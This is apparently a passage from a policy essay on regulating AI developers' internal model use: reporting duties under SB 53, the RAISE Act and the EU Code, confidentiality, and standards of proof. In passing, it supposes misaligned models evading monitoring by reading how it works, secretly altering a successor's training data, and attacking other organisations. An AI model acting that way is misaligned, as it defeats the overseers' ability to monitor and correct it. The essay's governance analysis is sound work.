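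Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, for instance whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. That is consistent with the argument for tying the standard of proof to access, but regulators would depend on companies to report such uses honestly. Regulators could instead apply the duties once the total computing power a company uses to run a model passes a set threshold. This would be easier to verify, but it could include a harmless model that does a lot of work and miss a dangerous one that does little.

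The second gap arises because companies can change an internal model every day. In California and New York, the developer decides which changes are large enough to require new disclosures. The EU's Code also relies on the developer to notice when a change has seriously undermined its earlier safety argument. In the invented example, the chance that a misaligned model does irreversible harm was 1 per cent in an isolated sandbox and 10 per cent with wide internal access. A company could go from the first to the second in nine steps of one percentage point and might call each step minor, but together they would lower the acceptable probability of misalignment from 4.8 to 0.9 per cent.

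Quarterly summaries can reach a regulator too late. If staff start using a model at a random point in the quarter, the next summary is about 45 days away on average. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after opening it to staff, so a regulator relying on the summaries could easily have learned of the model from the news. Evaluators working inside the company could see changes as they happened.

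Lack of information is the hardest gap to close, because a regulator can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the Department of Energy could demand a company's weights, but it would first have to know which company to ask. New York's register shows which companies to ask, but not which models they use internally or what those models can do.

The European inquiries are weak evidence that regulators can find out anyway, because in those cases models attacked other organisations and the developers disclosed the attacks. If a model had quietly altered its successor's training data, there would have been no outside victim to complain. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has since opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to report something like that.

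### What a report on internal use should contain

A developer may have to report on internal use under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code, which describe the duty differently. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a single report that would satisfy all three. A developer would write a new report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that the model was safe to use. The report could usually focus on the most capable or most dangerous internal model. Details about the risk posed by the developer's own employees would go mainly to regulators.

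That is in effect a safety case. It would be more useful to a regulator than a summary of tests, because the regulator could disagree with a particular step in the argument.

Charnock and colleagues are more concerned with the facts that a report should contain. They want companies to disclose information in four areas:

- **Capabilities:** how the model compares with public ones, its scores on tests of AI research, and the share of the company's internal computing power that goes to running it
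- **Use:** the tasks it performs, and whether it works without human direction for seconds, hours or days
- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors it, whether anyone has tried to fool the monitors, and how it scores on tests of misalignment
- **Governance:** who can use it, which uses the company forbids, and what staff will do if it behaves worryingly.

Many of these items would help an outsider estimate exposure. Suppose two companies report the same alignment results, but one lets its model work on training code for days and the other has a person check the work every hour. The first company needs a stronger argument, and a regulator who saw only those results wouldn't know that.

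### Secrecy, security and burden

Companies can fairly object that a report could reveal how a developer trains its models, or that it has finished a large new one, months before release. If it showed that the company had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might speed up their own. Charnock and colleagues propose giving sensitive details only to regulators and to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements. The public would get summaries, and some facts could come out after a short delay.

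This answers most of the commercial objection, as long as regulators can keep secrets. Kwon and Casper note that officials have ways to check confidential information in banking, nuclear power and medicine. But those arrangements need secure facilities and expert staff, and a regulator without them would be a good target for anyone trying to steal the developers' secrets.

The security objection is more serious for misalignment, because a misaligned model that read a detailed account of a company's monitoring could use it to evade that monitoring, as an attacker could. Keeping the details out of public documents helps with both, but the company would also need to keep them from the model itself. That could be awkward if staff relied on the model to write and review documents.

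The easiest objection to answer is that reporting would be too burdensome. Difficult tests of AI research take a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably, so Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Developers already run many of these tests before release. A single report for all three jurisdictions would save more work, although regulators would have to agree to accept it.

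Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can't fully protect a company's reputation, because a regulator may still dislike what it reads. That doesn't seem like a reason to disclose less, since the regulator ought to find out if a company lets a model change training code without review.

### Duties to report or a standard of proof

The laws in force require developers to assess risks but do not specify how convincing the assessment must be. The California Assembly (2025) says in an analysis of SB 53 that the bill prescribes no particular standards for developers' disclosures. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's framework. This definition sets the size of the loss but no limit on its probability, so it would not distinguish a company that reported a 0.1 per cent chance of misalignment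 from one that reported 10 per cent.

The EU comes a little closer because it requires developers to reduce systemic risk as well as assess it, but the Code lets each developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that frontier AI laws should make developers publish and implement safety frameworks. Such laws can hold a company to its own standard, but they do little if that standard is too low.

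The newer bills would mostly change who reviews the evidence and what happens if nobody is convinced by it. Under SB 53, a company can release a model once it has done its assessment and made the required disclosures, even if officials find them unpersuasive. The MONITOR Act would make the company wait for the regulator's approval. This could raise the standard of proof considerably, even if no law set a maximum probability of misalignment, as long as the regulator was willing to refuse.

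Only the SAFE AI Act might produce a standard of proof for alignment, because it would have the government set standards for internal use and release. Its evaluators would face the same difficulty as the companies, since nobody yet has a reliable test for hidden goals. They could start with monitoring, which they can test, and limit a model's access to training code until the company has shown that its monitoring works.
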